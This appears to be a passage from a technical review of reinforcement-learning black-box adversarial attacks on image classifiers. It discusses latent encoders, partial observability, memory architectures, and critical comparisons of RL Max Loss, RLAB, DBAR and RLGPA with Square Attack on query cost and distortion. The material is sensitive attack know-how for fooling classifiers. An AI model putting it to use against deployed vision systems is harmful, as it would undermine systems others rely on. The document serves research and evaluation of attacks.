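A classifier also amplifies a perturbation most when the attack targets that classifier. In Liao and colleagues' experiments, attacks with a budget of 4 cut Inception v3's accuracy to 14.5% when they used its own gradients, alone or together with those of other networks. Attacks made on Inception v4 cut it only to 61.2%. A black-box attacker can't use the victim as an encoder, so the policy's features may respond weakly to the changes that affect the victim most.

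A large change in the code isn't necessarily informative. If the code contained only the victim's margin, every successful change to the image would show up clearly, but the policy couldn't tell which pixels had affected the margin or how much further each could move.

Work on current encoders suggests that their embeddings do change when an image changes slightly. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six large encoders from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of everyday edit, such as JPEG compression and changes in brightness. They found that the embeddings were generally not robust to these edits and became less useful for tasks such as classification. They propose extra training that makes embeddings more stable. This helps most users, but it could make the encoder worse for an attack policy, which needs to detect the small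 changes it makes to an image.

*A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) reports that FGSM measurably shifted CLIP's embeddings even at small budgets, and that stronger attacks shifted them further. Attacked images also gathered in one region of the embedding space, which made them detectable. An attack policy could probably use such an embedding to estimate how heavily it had altered an image, which the RL Max Loss agent cannot observe directly. But if different perturbations push images towards the same region, the embedding may carry little information about which pixels changed.

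### Observing a code and acting on one

Papers that mention a "latent space" can mean two different designs. With a latent observation, the policy receives the code but changes the pixels, as in the attack by Domico and colleagues. If two images share a code, the policy can't tell them apart. With a latent action space, the policy changes the code and a decoder $D$ turns the result into an image:

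$$z_{t+1} = z_t + a_t, \qquad x_{t+1} = D(z_{t+1})$$

The main drawback is that the decoder can't produce every perturbation, because a code of 768 numbers can vary in only 768 independent ways, however many pixels the image has.

Suppose a decoder for the three-pixel cat can only add the same amount $z$ to every pixel. The margin becomes $0.2 + 1.5z$, so the label flips only if $z$ is below about −0.133. With an L-infinity budget of 0.1, no attack through this decoder can succeed, although an attacker who could change the pixels separately would need a budget of only 0.057. The policy would fail even if it observed the complete state.

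A latent action space can remove the problem of a lossy observation. If the victim receives $D(z_t)$ and the decoder $D$ is deterministic, then $z_t$ determines every pixel of the current image, so a policy that observes $z_t$ has complete information about that image. The policy may still need the original image, the label and the step count.

*Black-box attacks on image classification model with advantage actor-critic algorithm* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2023) uses a latent action space. The method compresses each image by variational inference, as in a variational autoencoder, and adds a perturbation to the resulting code at every step of an MDP. In advantage actor-critic, the critic estimates the value of each state, and the actor learns to repeat actions whose return was higher than that estimate.

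Kang and colleagues report that the attack produced adversarial images for most ImageNet samples in a limited number of steps and greatly reduced the classifier's accuracy. The decoder's range must therefore contain many images that fool the classifier. This result concerns what the policy can produce, so it isn't evidence about partial observability. Measuring how much the compression weakens the attack would require training the same policy with pixel actions.

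The success rate of any attack of this kind can overstate the attack's effect, because decoding an unchanged code doesn't return the original image exactly. The autoencoder in the experiments by Liao and colleagues reduced accuracy on unattacked images from 76.7% to 58.3%, so it caused errors on at least 24% of the images that the classifier had labelled correctly. A researcher could correct for this by adding only the difference $D(z_t) - D(z_0)$ to the original image, which also preserves the fine detail that the decoder would blur.

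Other attacks work in a latent space but don't use a policy to build up changes step by step. *Generating Adversarial Attacks in the Latent Space* (2023) trains an encoder and decoder to produce a realistic adversarial image directly, and *Vector quantization based query efficient attack* searches a discrete latent space. Domico and colleagues suggest that latent-space distortions could make their own attack more efficient and successful. The policy would have fewer numbers to choose, whereas AutoAttacker had difficulty choosing 784 for each action.

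### Testing what a code retains

A probe is a small network that learns to predict some quantity from a frozen encoder's output. If it succeeds on new images, the code contains information about that quantity. The decoders that Allakhverdov and colleagues trained are probes for the whole image, but an attack policy needs more specific information. A researcher could test for it as follows:

1. Run attacks on many images and save the altered images from every stage. Clean images alone would not show whether the code registers perturbations.
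2. Put all versions of an original in either the training set or the test set, so that the probe can't succeed by memorising originals.
3. Train probes to predict the perturbation $x_t - x_0$, the change in the victim's margin after a given action, and the sign of the victim's gradient at each pixel.
4. Train the same probes on raw pixels, and compare both with a constant guess.

The margin probe should predict the effect of an action because a score-based attacker already receives the current image's scores. The gradient probe requires white-box access, which a researcher has even when the simulated attacker doesn't.

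Predicting the gradient's signs could be useful even at low accuracy. If a fraction $p$ of the signs is correct and the errors are unrelated to the size of the gradient's entries, a small step in the predicted direction raises the loss $2p - 1$ times as much as an FGSM step of the same size. At 55% accuracy, that is a tenth as much. Random signs on a CIFAR-10 image typically raise or lower the loss by only about 2% as much as the FGSM step, if the entries are of similar size. But some of the 55% might come from signs that are the same for most images, so it should be compared with the accuracy of guessing the same signs for every image.

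A probe may fail only because it is too small or has too little data. A more direct test would be to search for two images with nearly the same code but very different margins, by optimising a perturbation to change the victim's margin while penalising changes to the code. Such a pair would prove that the encoder can obscure a change that affects the victim's margin. The researcher would then have to check how often an attack policy produces such images, since the optimiser might find pairs that no policy would reach.

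## How missing information affects the learning of an attack policy

A victim with only two inputs is enough to show what happens to training when an encoder hides something the attack needs. Its score is

$$g = x_1x_2$$

and the attacker wants to lower it. The value $x_2$ is +1 or −1 with equal chance and stays fixed for the whole episode. The encoder shows the policy only $x_1$, which starts at 0.5. At each of five steps the attacker moves $x_1$ up or down by 0.1, and the reward is the fall in the score. Lowering $x_1$ earns 0.1 if $x_2$ is +1 and loses 0.1 if it is −1. Raising $x_1$ does the opposite.

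A policy that sees both values always picks the right direction and lowers the score by 0.5. A memoryless policy that sees only $x_1$ leaves the score unchanged on average, because it chooses its moves with the same probabilities whatever $x_2$ is, and any decrease in the score for one value of $x_2$ is cancelled by an equal increase for the other.

If the policy remembers its first move and the reward for it, it has to guess only once. If the guess is right, the total reward is 0.5. If it is wrong, the policy loses 0.1 and then gains 0.4 over the remaining four steps, for a total of 0.3. The average is therefore 0.4. A policy that observes both $x_1$ and the victim's score can divide the score by $x_1$ to find $x_2$, and so get the full 0.5.

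Now suppose the environment rejects harmful steps, as it does in RL Max Loss, so that each one only wastes a query.

| What the policy uses | Average fall, all steps kept | Average fall, harmful steps rejected | Queries wasted per episode, with rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| $x_1$ and the victim's score | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| $x_1$, plus its first move and reward | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
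| $x_1$ alone, guessing at random until $x_1$ moves | 0 | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| $x_1$ alone, always the same move | 0 | 0.25 | 2.5 |

Russo and Proutiere recommend that attackers of reinforcement-learning agents compress states into a few extracted features. They assume a one-to-one mapping between states and features, so their compression, unlike the encoder in this example, loses no information.

### Gradients that cancel

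PPO and similar methods estimate how the expected return changes with the policy's parameters and move the parameters uphill. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy lowers $x_1$, the same at every step, and suppose the environment keeps all steps. The expected return for a given $x_2$ is

$$0.5\,x_2\,(2p-1)$$

and its slope with respect to $p$ is just $x_2$. Half the episodes push $p$ up and half push it down equally hard, so the average gradient is zero at every value of $p$.

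In practice the batches are finite. If 55 of 100 episodes happen to have $x_2 = +1$, the average slope is 0.1 and $p$ rises a little, but the next batch is as likely to lower it. The policy drifts and its reward stays flat. The flat reward looks much like the result of a badly chosen learning rate or a victim that is hard to fool.

The gradients don't cancel completely if one hidden value is more common. With $x_2 = +1$ in 60% of episodes, the average slope is 0.2, and the policy learns to lower $x_1$ every time. It then gains 0.5 in 60% of episodes and loses 0.5 in the rest, for an average gain of 0.1. This is one way an attack policy could learn to rely on changes that work on most images but backfire on the others.

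### Biased value estimates

Many algorithms train their value function by bootstrapping, which means updating one estimate towards another. The simplest version, TD(0), moves the value of the current observation towards the reward plus the discounted value of the next observation. With full observation, this converges to the true values. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, proved that with hidden states it converges instead to the solution of

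$$V(o) = \sum_s P(s \mid o)\Big[R(s) + \gamma \sum_{o'} P(o' \mid s)\,V(o')\Big]$$

where $P(s \mid o)$ is the long-run share of visits to observation $o$ in which the hidden state is $s$. In general this differs from the average of the true values, $\sum_s P(s \mid o)V(s)$. The term $V(o')$ is an average over every way of reaching $o'$, so it ignores what the last step revealed.

The bias appears in the toy attack if harmful steps are rejected and the policy always lowers $x_1$. When $x_2 = +1$, the policy observes $x_1 = 0.5$ once and then gains 0.5. When $x_2 = -1$, it observes $x_1 = 0.5$ five times and gains nothing. The average future gain over these six observations is $0.5/6 \approx 0.083$.

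TD(0) without a discount gives 0.25 instead. The visit in the good episode pulls the estimate $V$ towards 0.5, and the last visit in the bad episode pulls it towards 0, so it settles halfway. The other four visits have no effect because the policy sees 0.5 again after each rejection, which makes $V$ itself the target for the update. Each of these rejections proves that $x_2$ is −1 and that this policy will gain nothing more, but the TD error is still zero.

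Bootstrapping can also hide the importance of an early move. For example, the toy attack could start with an extra step in which action A sets $x_2$ to +1 and action B sets it to −1, with no reward for either. A memoryless policy could choose A, then lower $x_1$ five times and gain 0.5. But both actions lead to the same observation, $x_1 = 0.5$, so TD(0) gives them the same value. Singh and colleagues use a similar example to show that Q-learning, the algorithm behind DQN, has the same problem. A real attack would have it too if its early changes were too fine for the encoder to register.

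Errors in the values can then lead the agent to choose wrongly even where the observation identifies the state. Whitehead and Ballard (1991), in *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error*, studied a corridor of seven positions leading to a goal, in which the third and sixth look the same. The learned value of the shared observation falls between the two true values, so it is too high for the position further from the goal. An agent that has just left that position then learns to turn back towards it. They found that the best policy was unstable. Even an agent that started with it learned to depart from it, and in general such an agent switches between policies without settling.

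Monte Carlo evaluation avoids the bias by averaging the rewards that actually followed each observation and action. In *Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems*, Jaakkola, Singh and Jordan combined it with small shifts of the policy towards the actions with the highest averages, and proved that the method reaches a local maximum among random memoryless policies. Complete returns vary more than one-step estimates, so an attacker would probably need more queries to average out the noise. PPO can blend the two kinds of estimate, while DQN and the DDPG algorithm in AutoAttacker normally bootstrap after a single step, so they are more exposed to the bias.

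### Random policies and wasted queries

An MDP always has a deterministic policy that is at least as good as any random one. Singh and colleagues showed that this is false for memoryless policies in a POMDP. In their example, two states look the same. Action A is right in the first state and action B in the second. The right action pays $R$ and leads to the other state, while the wrong one costs $R$ and changes nothing. With $R = 1$ and a discount of 0.9, the returns are:

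- 10 for a policy that sees the state
- −8 at best for a deterministic memoryless policy, which is right at most once and then wrong for ever
- 0 for tossing a coin at every step
- at least 8 for alternating between A and B, which requires remembering whose turn it is

All these gaps grow in proportion to $R$, so in the worst case, confusing just two states can make the gap arbitrarily large. But in an attack that rejects harmful changes, a bad choice wastes only one query.

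In the toy attack with rejection, a deterministic memoryless policy repeats one rejected step forever in half the episodes, wasting a query each time, so allowing more steps wouldn't help. Kaelbling (1996) gives a similar example of a robot looking for a printer, in which any deterministic policy that ignores hidden state takes infinitely many steps on average.

Randomness frees the policy, but only if it stops guessing once it has the answer. A coin toss at every step still lowers the score by just 0.25 on average, because the policy goes on wasting half its queries after it has found the right direction. A better policy tosses the coin only while $x_1$ is 0.5. Once $x_1$ reaches 0.4, the accepted step has shown that $x_2$ is +1, and the policy can keep lowering $x_1$. This achieves

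$$0.1\sum_{t=1}^{5}\big(1 - 2^{-t}\big) \approx 0.40$$

without memory, because the environment's acceptance rule has recorded the answer in the image. Researchers often test a trained policy by taking its most probable action every time. In an attack with rejection, that could turn a good policy into one that gets stuck.

McCallum describes a different approach, an algorithm called Lion that avoids aliased states. Lion gives any state with inconsistent rewards such a low value that the policy never returns to it. This requires a deterministic world and a route to the goal without aliased states. The toy attack has no such route because its first observation is aliased.

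Even finding the best memoryless policy can be hard. With the full state, a linear program finds an optimal policy efficiently. With partial observations, finding the best deterministic memoryless policy is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the problem's size. Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2011), in *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs*, credit this result to earlier work, including a 1994 paper by Littman. They prove that the problem is still hard when the policy can choose randomly, even if it observes nothing and draws every action from one fixed distribution. An individual attack may be much easier than the worst case, as the toy attack is.

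### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to add the original image, or its difference from the current one, to the policy's input. This takes no extra queries because the attacker already has both images, and it shows which values the policy has changed and how much budget is left. In the toy attack, though, it reveals $x_2$ only if the environment rejects harmful steps. Otherwise the difference records only the policy's own moves, which are the same for both values of $x_2$. Passing the original through the same encoder as the current image may not help, since the encoder could discard the perturbation. Giving the policy the pixel difference directly avoids this problem but brings back the large input that the encoder was supposed to remove.

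In the toy attack, the victim's outputs fully make up for the missing information. Using them takes almost no extra work in a score-based attack, because the attacker already needs them to compute the rewards, but a label-only attacker doesn't have the scores.

Even a score-based attacker can't always identify its victim from a single score. Victims A and B, for example, gave the same image the same score, so a policy had to change a pixel and compare two scores to tell the victims apart.

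Stacking makes such comparisons possible by giving the policy the last few observations at once. The stack's contents matter more than its length. In the toy attack without rejection, a stack of past $x_1$ values doesn't help at any length, but adding just the previous action and reward raises the average from 0 to 0.4. Stacking also makes the input larger (four CIFAR-10 images contain 12,288 numbers), and the policy still can't use anything older than the stack.

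A recurrent policy instead keeps a memory vector, which it updates at every step from the new observation, the last action and the previous memory. It can retain an early result for hundreds of queries. But it has to use the same rewards to learn both what to retain and how to act, and training has to process steps in order and pass gradients back through them. If the policy can't observe rewards or scores, it has nothing useful to remember about $x_2$ until the environment rejects a step.

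A designer can also give the critic the full state during training while the policy gets only the partial observation. In the toy attack with rejection, such a critic would assign the always-lower policy a starting value of 0.5 when $x_2$ is +1 and 0 when it is −1, which removes the bias from bootstrapping. But the policy still couldn't observe $x_2$, so if the environment kept all steps, the gradients would cancel exactly as before. This remedy therefore works best for a policy with memory or some other clue to the hidden value, because more accurate feedback would help it learn to use that clue.

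The attacker does not need the critic at attack time, so the critic's extra inputs have to be available only during training. An attacker always has the original image and the step count, so it could give these to the policy too. Restricting an input to the critic makes more sense for something the attacker has only in training, such as the internal values of a substitute classifier.

### Comparisons of memory methods on other tasks

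Several recent studies compare how well different memory methods train in general. None of them involves attacks on classifiers, so they don't show how much the methods would help an attacker.

In *RLBenchNet*, Smirnov and Gu (2025) trained seven kinds of network with PPO, keeping the number of parameters roughly equal. They tested networks without memory, with and without four stacked observations, and two recurrent designs (LSTM and GRU). They also tested transformers, which look back over a stretch of past inputs, and Mamba, a newer type of network that carries a running summary forward.

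In CartPole, a pole-balancing task, stacking four observations, LSTM and GRU all reached the maximum score of about 500 without velocities. Stacking also did well on a lunar landing task without velocities, where LSTM and GRU levelled off at a lower score. This makes sense because a few recent positions are enough to work out a velocity. Only Mamba-2 and the two transformers learned a maze task that required remembering an object for much longer. LSTM, GRU and the networks without memory did no better there than random exploration.

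Memory also slowed training. Mamba processed steps 4.5 times as fast as LSTM, and the network without memory was about 1.3 times as fast as Mamba. The difference would be smaller in an attack where an image encoder or queries to the victim take up most of the computation.

Newer memory architectures don't always perform better than older ones. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025) tested agents that must handle new tasks without further training. It found that, on a simulated walking robot with unreliable observations, replacing GRU memory with a transformer or a state-space model (the family that includes Mamba) always reduced performance. *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026) compares memories of bounded size over long runs. Bounded size would matter to an attacker who makes thousands of queries per image.

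*Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that on robot control tasks, recurrent agents with positions or velocities hidden from them more often than not beat memoryless agents that saw everything. The recurrent networks must therefore have helped in some way other than by recovering the missing information. So if a recurrent attack policy beat a memoryless one, that alone wouldn't show that partial observability had been the problem.

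Tao and colleagues propose to look first for a performance gap between agents that see more and less of the state, with other factors roughly equal. They call a task with such a gap "memory improvable". The type of memory also matters. In the toy attack without rejection, the gap is 0.5, but remembering observations and actions closes none of it unless the policy also remembers rewards or scores. Tao and colleagues allow for the limits of memory in their version of the game Battleship by distinguishing an agent that sees all its past hits and misses from one that also sees the ships. Memory can make up for not seeing past shots, but it may never reveal everything the second agent sees.

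### Varying the victim's feedback

The closest experiment on image classifiers is the traffic-sign study by Bakos and colleagues, which varied what the victim returned. They trained a PPO agent against each of three classifiers under four conditions:

- the predicted label alone
- the label and the true confidence for every class
- the label and its true confidence, with random numbers for the other classes
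- the label and its true confidence only

Each combination trained for about 24 hours. The confidences did not affect the rewards, so they could help the agent only as inputs. Bakos and colleagues measured the lifetime success rate, the share of all training episodes in which the agent fooled the victim.

| Victim | Lifetime success rate | Pixels changed per success | Classes where all true confidences worked best | Classes where the label alone worked best | Classes where random numbers worked best |
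|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | about 74% | 9.1 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| DenseNet121 | about 83% | 6.5 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| MobileNetV2 | about 73% | 8.6 | 11 | 2 | 4 |

The last three columns count the classes, out of 43, in which one condition beat all the others by at least one percentage point.

Agents that received more accurate information learned faster at first, but by the end the four conditions were within one or two points of each other for every victim. Feedback therefore seems to have affected the speed of learning more than the final result. The difference in speed would matter to an attacker with few queries. The result is also consistent with the agent having seen the complete state in every condition, so the experiment tested the effect of feedback rather than image compression.

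Most surprisingly, for one class of traffic sign with MobileNetV2, the random numbers meant as a defence raised the success rate by up to 30 points over the label alone and by 16 to 17 points over the other two conditions. Bakos and colleagues suggest that the agent exploited the randomness as an extra source of information. This is hard to accept, because the victim drew the numbers independently of the image, so they added only noise to what the agent already got from the label and its true confidence.

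The noise could have helped in another way, for example by making the agent explore more varied changes. The advantage for that class could also be due to chance. Bakos and colleagues trained with a single fixed random seed, and with 43 classes and three victims, a few large differences might appear even if the noise had no effect. Repeating the runs with other seeds would show whether the advantage is real.

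## Whether trained attack policies beat search on each image

A fair test of whether experience helps an attacker would compare a trained policy with a per-image search on images that neither has attacked before, with the same access to the victim classifier and the same budget. Domico and colleagues came closest to this. They trained agents on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, against the convolutional networks ResNet-50 and VGG-16 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. Each agent trained for 1,200 PPO updates on one set of images and then attacked a second set. The per-image searches, Square Attack, HopSkipJump and Bandits, attacked only the second set.

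### How much the agents improved

RL Max Loss, the agent with a fixed L2 budget of 0.3, gained the most from training. Its success rate rose by an average of 8.7% on ViT-B/16, 9.3% on ResNet-50 and 13.2% on VGG-16. Training also cut its mean number of queries by up to 11.3% on CIFAR-10 and 16.9% on SVHN. The success rate of RL Min Norm, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error, rose by between 5.1% and 9.7%, but it needed fewer queries after training only on VGG-16.

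These gains are smaller than the 19.4% rise in success and 53.2% fall in queries claimed in the abstract of the paper's first version. The two versions describe different experiments, so the older figures, though still useful, don't describe the agents in the current version. The first version used only CIFAR-10 and one victim model, allowed RL Max Loss a budget of 0.5, and reported the median number of queries instead of the mean.

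Across both agents, both datasets and all three victim models, success on new images was between 2 points lower and 4 points higher than on the training images, so the agents did not simply memorise the images they trained on.

An untrained agent can already attack images, though, because it changes values more or less at random and the environment keeps the changes that help, which amounts to random search. In the first version of the paper, the agents succeeded on 65.6% of images in their first 100 episodes, with a median of 1,279 queries, compared with 69.1% and 784 queries for Square Attack. In their last 100 of 5,000 episodes, they succeeded on 82.2% with 831 queries. Training therefore helped a lot, but the agents had most of their final success rate almost from the start. The mean perturbation also grew from 0.361 to 0.411 during training, so part of the gain may have come from more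 distortion.

### The comparison at equal distortion

The table gives each attack's success rate on the second set of images, followed by the mean number of queries in its successful attacks. The mean L2 distortion was 0.30 for every attack except RL Min Norm, which has no fixed budget.

| Dataset and victim | RL Max Loss | Square Attack | Bandits | HopSkipJump | RL Min Norm (distortion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
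| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 59%, 315 | 53%, 335 | 44%, 635 | 31%, 681 | 62%, 155 (0.35) |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 64%, 259 | 61%, 350 | 47%, 662 | 36%, 637 | 55%, 103 (0.29) |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B/16 | 28%, 332 | 31%, 344 | 8%, 516 | 13%, 904 | 17%, 148 (0.12) |
| SVHN, ResNet-50 | 45%, 285 | 48%, 263 | 39%, 556 | 30%, 705 | 53%, 249 (0.36) |
| SVHN, VGG-16 | 60%, 255 | 48%, 273 | 46%, 537 | 38%, 639 | 65%, 186 (0.42) |
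| SVHN, ViT-B/16 | 32%, 344 | 29%, 262 | 14%, 589 | 12%, 923 | 18%, 192 (0.18) |

Domico and colleagues report up to 17% more success with 31% fewer queries. This result is for RL Min Norm on SVHN with VGG-16, where it succeeded on 65% of images and Square Attack on 48%. But RL Min Norm's mean distortion was 0.42, 40% more than Square Attack's, so some of its successes must have exceeded 0.30 and would have counted as failures under Square Attack's rules. The success of RL Max Loss rose sharply when its distortion budget increased, so extra distortion could account for much of the 17-point difference.

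RL Max Loss gives a fairer comparison on the same task. It still clearly beat Square Attack, succeeding on 60% of images with 255 queries, compared with 48% with 273.

RL Max Loss has its largest lead over Square Attack on SVHN with VGG-16. It trails by three points on CIFAR-10 with ViT-B/16 and on SVHN with ResNet-50. Averaged over all six tasks, RL Max Loss succeeds on 48% of images with 298 queries, while Square Attack succeeds on 45% with 305. Without the SVHN and VGG-16 task, RL Max Loss's average lead in success shrinks to about one point.

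Differences of three points might disappear if the policies were retrained. In the first version of the paper, RL Max Loss had a success rate of 75% on unseen images, plus or minus 6 points. The current comparison gives no such spread, so it is hard to tell which of the smaller differences are real.

RL Max Loss beats Bandits by 6 to 20 points and HopSkipJump by 15 to 28. HopSkipJump receives only labels, while the agents receive class scores, so part of its deficit comes from having less information. Square Attack has the same access as the agents and is a stronger baseline than either, so the comparison with it matters most.

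The success rates are probably somewhat inflated. Domico and colleagues say that with a budget of zero, the rate would equal one minus the victim's accuracy, which implies that images the victim already mislabelled count as successes. If they counted these images as successes for every attack, the gaps between attacks in percentage points wouldn't change.

### Why the mean number of queries can mislead

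The query figures leave out failed attacks, which can make a weak attack look fast. Suppose an attack needs 100, 200 and 900 queries to succeed on three images, a mean of 400. With a limit of 500 queries, it fails on the third image and its mean drops to 150, although it is no more efficient.

On CIFAR-10 with ViT-B/16, RL Min Norm's successful attacks took 148 queries on average, compared with 344 for Square Attack, but it succeeded on only 17% of images, compared with 31%. If the images it succeeded on were mostly easy ones, Square Attack might have solved them in as few queries.

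An attacker pays for failures too. If an attack succeeds with probability $s$, uses $q$ queries on average when it succeeds, and uses its whole limit of $B$ queries when it fails, then each success costs

$$C = q + \frac{1-s}{s}\,B$$

The fraction is the average number of failures per success. Counting failures, with an assumed limit of 1,000 queries, reverses the ranking on SVHN with ViT-B/16. RL Max Loss averages 82 more queries than Square Attack when it succeeds, but it fails less often, so its total including failed attacks is about 2,470 queries per success, compared with 2,710 for Square Attack. The ranking also reverses on CIFAR-10 with the same type of victim, where RL Max Loss has the lower mean for successful attacks but a total of about 2,900 queries per success, compared with 2,570 for Square Attack.

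Plotting the share of images solved against the number of queries would avoid the problem, because failures would count at every point on the curve.

### How many attacks repay the training

Training uses queries before the policy has saved any. The number of successful attacks needed to break even is the number of training queries divided by the queries saved per success. RL Max Loss saved the most on CIFAR-10 with VGG-16, where its mean was 91 below Square Attack's. If training took one million queries, the attacker would need

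$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{350-259} \approx 11{,}000$$

successful attacks on that victim to recover them. Including the cost of failures, again with a limit of 1,000 queries, raises the saving to about 168 per success and lowers the break-even point to about 6,000.

The figure of one million training queries is an assumption, and probably too low. Each training step takes one query, so 1,200 updates would fit into a million queries only if the agent took about 830 steps per update. The first version of the paper lists 4,096 steps and 32 parallel copies of the environment. If the current agents kept these settings, training took about 4.9 million queries if the copies shared the 4,096 steps, or about 157 million if each copy took that many.

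| Steps per update | Training queries | Break-even, saving 91 | Break-even, saving 168 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 833 | 1 million | 11,000 | 6,000 |
| 4,096 in total | 4.9 million | 54,000 | 29,000 |
| 4,096 in each of 32 environments | 157 million | 1.7 million | 940,000 |

The middle row fits the scale of the first version, where 5,000 training episodes of roughly 1,000 queries each would total about five million queries. On tasks where the agent needs more queries per success than Square Attack, such as CIFAR-10 with ViT-B/16, no number of attacks would make up for the queries used in training.

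Domico and colleagues reply that an attacker could spread the training over time or use a substitute classifier. Spreading out the training doesn't reduce the number of queries the attacker needs, and it depends on the victim model staying the same throughout.

Huang and colleagues provide indirect evidence on whether a policy trained on a substitute would still work on the real victim. Perturbations that DBAR, their label-only attack, made against one CIFAR-10 classifier, VGG11, fooled another, ResNet20, 36% of the time, and those made against ResNet20 fooled VGG11 13% of the time. These rates were at least three times those of perturbations from HopSkipJump or the similar Boundary Attack, but far below DBAR's success on the classifiers it attacked directly. A policy that keeps querying the real victim should lose less effectiveness than a fixed perturbation does, because the environment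 would reject changes that don't work there. Nobody has yet measured how much of RL Max Loss's advantage would remain.

### Results under other rules

Three other attacks that use reinforcement learning are also reported to beat per-image search. Their results aren't directly comparable because the experiments use different norms and give the attacker different access. The L0 norm in the table counts how many values in the image have changed, however large the changes are.

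| Attack and test | Norm and access | Result | Baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLAB, ImageNet, ResNet-50 | L2, class scores | 100%, 169 reported queries | Square Attack: 99.8%, 401 queries |
| RLAB, ImageNet, VGG-16 | L2, class scores | 100%, 98 reported queries | Square Attack: 100%, 142; CG-Attack: 99.4%, 77 |
| DBAR, CIFAR-10, VGG11 | L-infinity, label only | 84% | HopSkipJump: 78%; Boundary Attack: 71% |
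| DBAR, STL10, VGG11 | L-infinity, label only | 78% | HopSkipJump: 90%; Boundary Attack: 59% |
| RLGPA, CIFAR-10, targeted, 1,000 queries, at most 5% of values changed | L0, label only | 24% | SparseEvo: 90%; Pointwise: 0% |
| RLGPA, the same with 2,000 queries | L0, label only | 99% | SparseEvo: 95%; Pointwise: 11% |
| RLGPA, 2,000 queries, at most 1% of values changed | L0, label only | 61% | SparseEvo: 25%; Pointwise: 0% |

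RLAB's advantage depends on what counts as a query. The 2023 paper by Sarkar and colleagues reports 169 queries for a whole attack and sets a limit of 3,500. Measuring how the victim responds to noise in each of the 12,544 patches of an ImageNet image takes more outputs than that limit, and about 74 times as many as the 169 reported queries. The reported figures are probably numbers of steps rather than victim outputs.

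Sarkar and colleagues argue in the 2025 version that these measurements take little time because a graphics processor can run them in parallel. That argument works for a company testing its own classifier, but not for an attacker who pays for each image. The measurements also make the comparison with Square Attack's 401 queries meaningless, because Square Attack gets only one output per query.

Even with fair counts, the contribution of RLAB's policy would be unclear, because the policy decides only how many patches change. Neither paper includes the natural control, which would use the same rankings with a fixed number of patches. The number of steps also depends heavily on noise strength. In the 2025 version, it fell from 981 at the weakest setting to 123 at the strongest, with the same type of policy.

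The DBAR results in the table come from its context-free version, which trains from scratch on each image. This makes it a per-image search, so its wins don't show whether experience from other images helps. With a limit of 20,000 queries and an L-infinity budget of 0.04, it beat or tied both baselines in seven of eight combinations of dataset and victim model. Boundary Attack was designed to reduce the L2 norm, so judging it by L-infinity probably put it at a disadvantage. On STL10, a set of larger photographs, DBAR lost to HopSkipJump by 12 points. Huang and colleagues attribute this loss to DBAR's difficulty in finding a first success.

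DBAR's context-aware version, which needs no queries once trained, fooled ResNet20 on half of its attempts on CIFAR-10 and about 60% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The context-free version reached 96% and 100% against the same type of victim. Training therefore replaced the queries for each image, but the attack succeeded much less often. Its success rate also declined slightly as training continued, because the policy could increase its reward more by shrinking its perturbations than by fooling the victim more often.

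Both of RLGPA's baselines, Pointwise and SparseEvo, also restore altered values to their originals. Pointwise does so greedily, while SparseEvo evolves a population of candidate masks. SparseEvo is far ahead at 1,000 queries, but RLGPA leads at 2,000, especially under the stricter limit of 1% of values altered.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the slow start to the policy's learning during the series of attacks. Group size probably matters more, because it sets a minimum number of queries that learning can't reduce. Even if every restoration succeeds, RLGPA needs over 1,000 queries at its standard group size to cut the number of altered values from 3,072 to 5% of that, and about 600 with its largest groups.

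RLGPA can break even on its training queries more easily than RL Max Loss because it learns while it attacks, so the same queries also serve the attack. Its policy made most of its progress within the first 40 images, which took at most 80,000 queries. On unseen images, the frozen policy's median number of altered values fell to 41.5 after 20 training images, 23 after 40 and 21.5 after 120.

But the untrained policy is a poor yardstick for this improvement. An untrained network tends to favour some arbitrary action, whether or not that action is any good. On a separate set of 100 images, Zhou and colleagues measured how often each version kept the target label with at most 1% of values changed:

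| How RLGPA chooses its actions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Trained policy | 59% |
| Always Memory at the standard group size | 57% |
| Fixed schedule | 50% |
| At random | 46% |
| Untrained network | 21% |

Choosing at random achieves about two thirds of the trained policy's improvement over the untrained network. The trained policy's lead over random choice is statistically significant, but its lead over the fixed schedule is not. Almost nothing can be saved against Memory.

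### Whether the sequence itself helps

A trained policy could beat per-image search because it has learned which changes usually work on a victim classifier, or because it responds well to what happens during an attack. Only the second would show that treating the attack as a sequence of decisions helps. Pretraining can be useful without a step-by-step policy. CG-Attack, for example, learns a distribution of perturbations on other classifiers and starts its search from that distribution. On VGG-16 it needed fewer queries than RLAB, even in the RLAB paper's own results.

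RL Max Loss has both a trained agent and an acceptance test, and either could improve its results. Its gain during training shows that learning helped, but the agent may have learned only a fixed preference for certain pixels and colours. In that case, only the acceptance test would respond to the classifier's outputs, as in Square Attack. The strong result on SVHN with VGG-16 could come from such a fixed preference or from an agent that also responds to those outputs.

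RLGPA provides the best evidence that responding to what happens during the search matters. When Zhou and colleagues shuffled the trained policy's information about the search, so that it received realistic inputs at the wrong times, its success rate fell from 59% to 48%. With no information about the search, it fell to 44%. The policy must therefore have learned to choose different actions at different stages. However, Memory also responds to the search and reached 57% without training, so the result doesn't show that a learned policy responds better than a simple rule.

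Two controls could settle the question for RL Max Loss. In one, an untrained agent would attack the same unseen images in the same environment, which would measure what training adds to random search. In the other, a trained agent would choose all its changes using only the original image, before sending any queries, with the acceptance test still in place. If it did as well as the ordinary agent, the advantage would come from pretraining, not from making decisions in sequence.

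## Comparison with direct gradient methods

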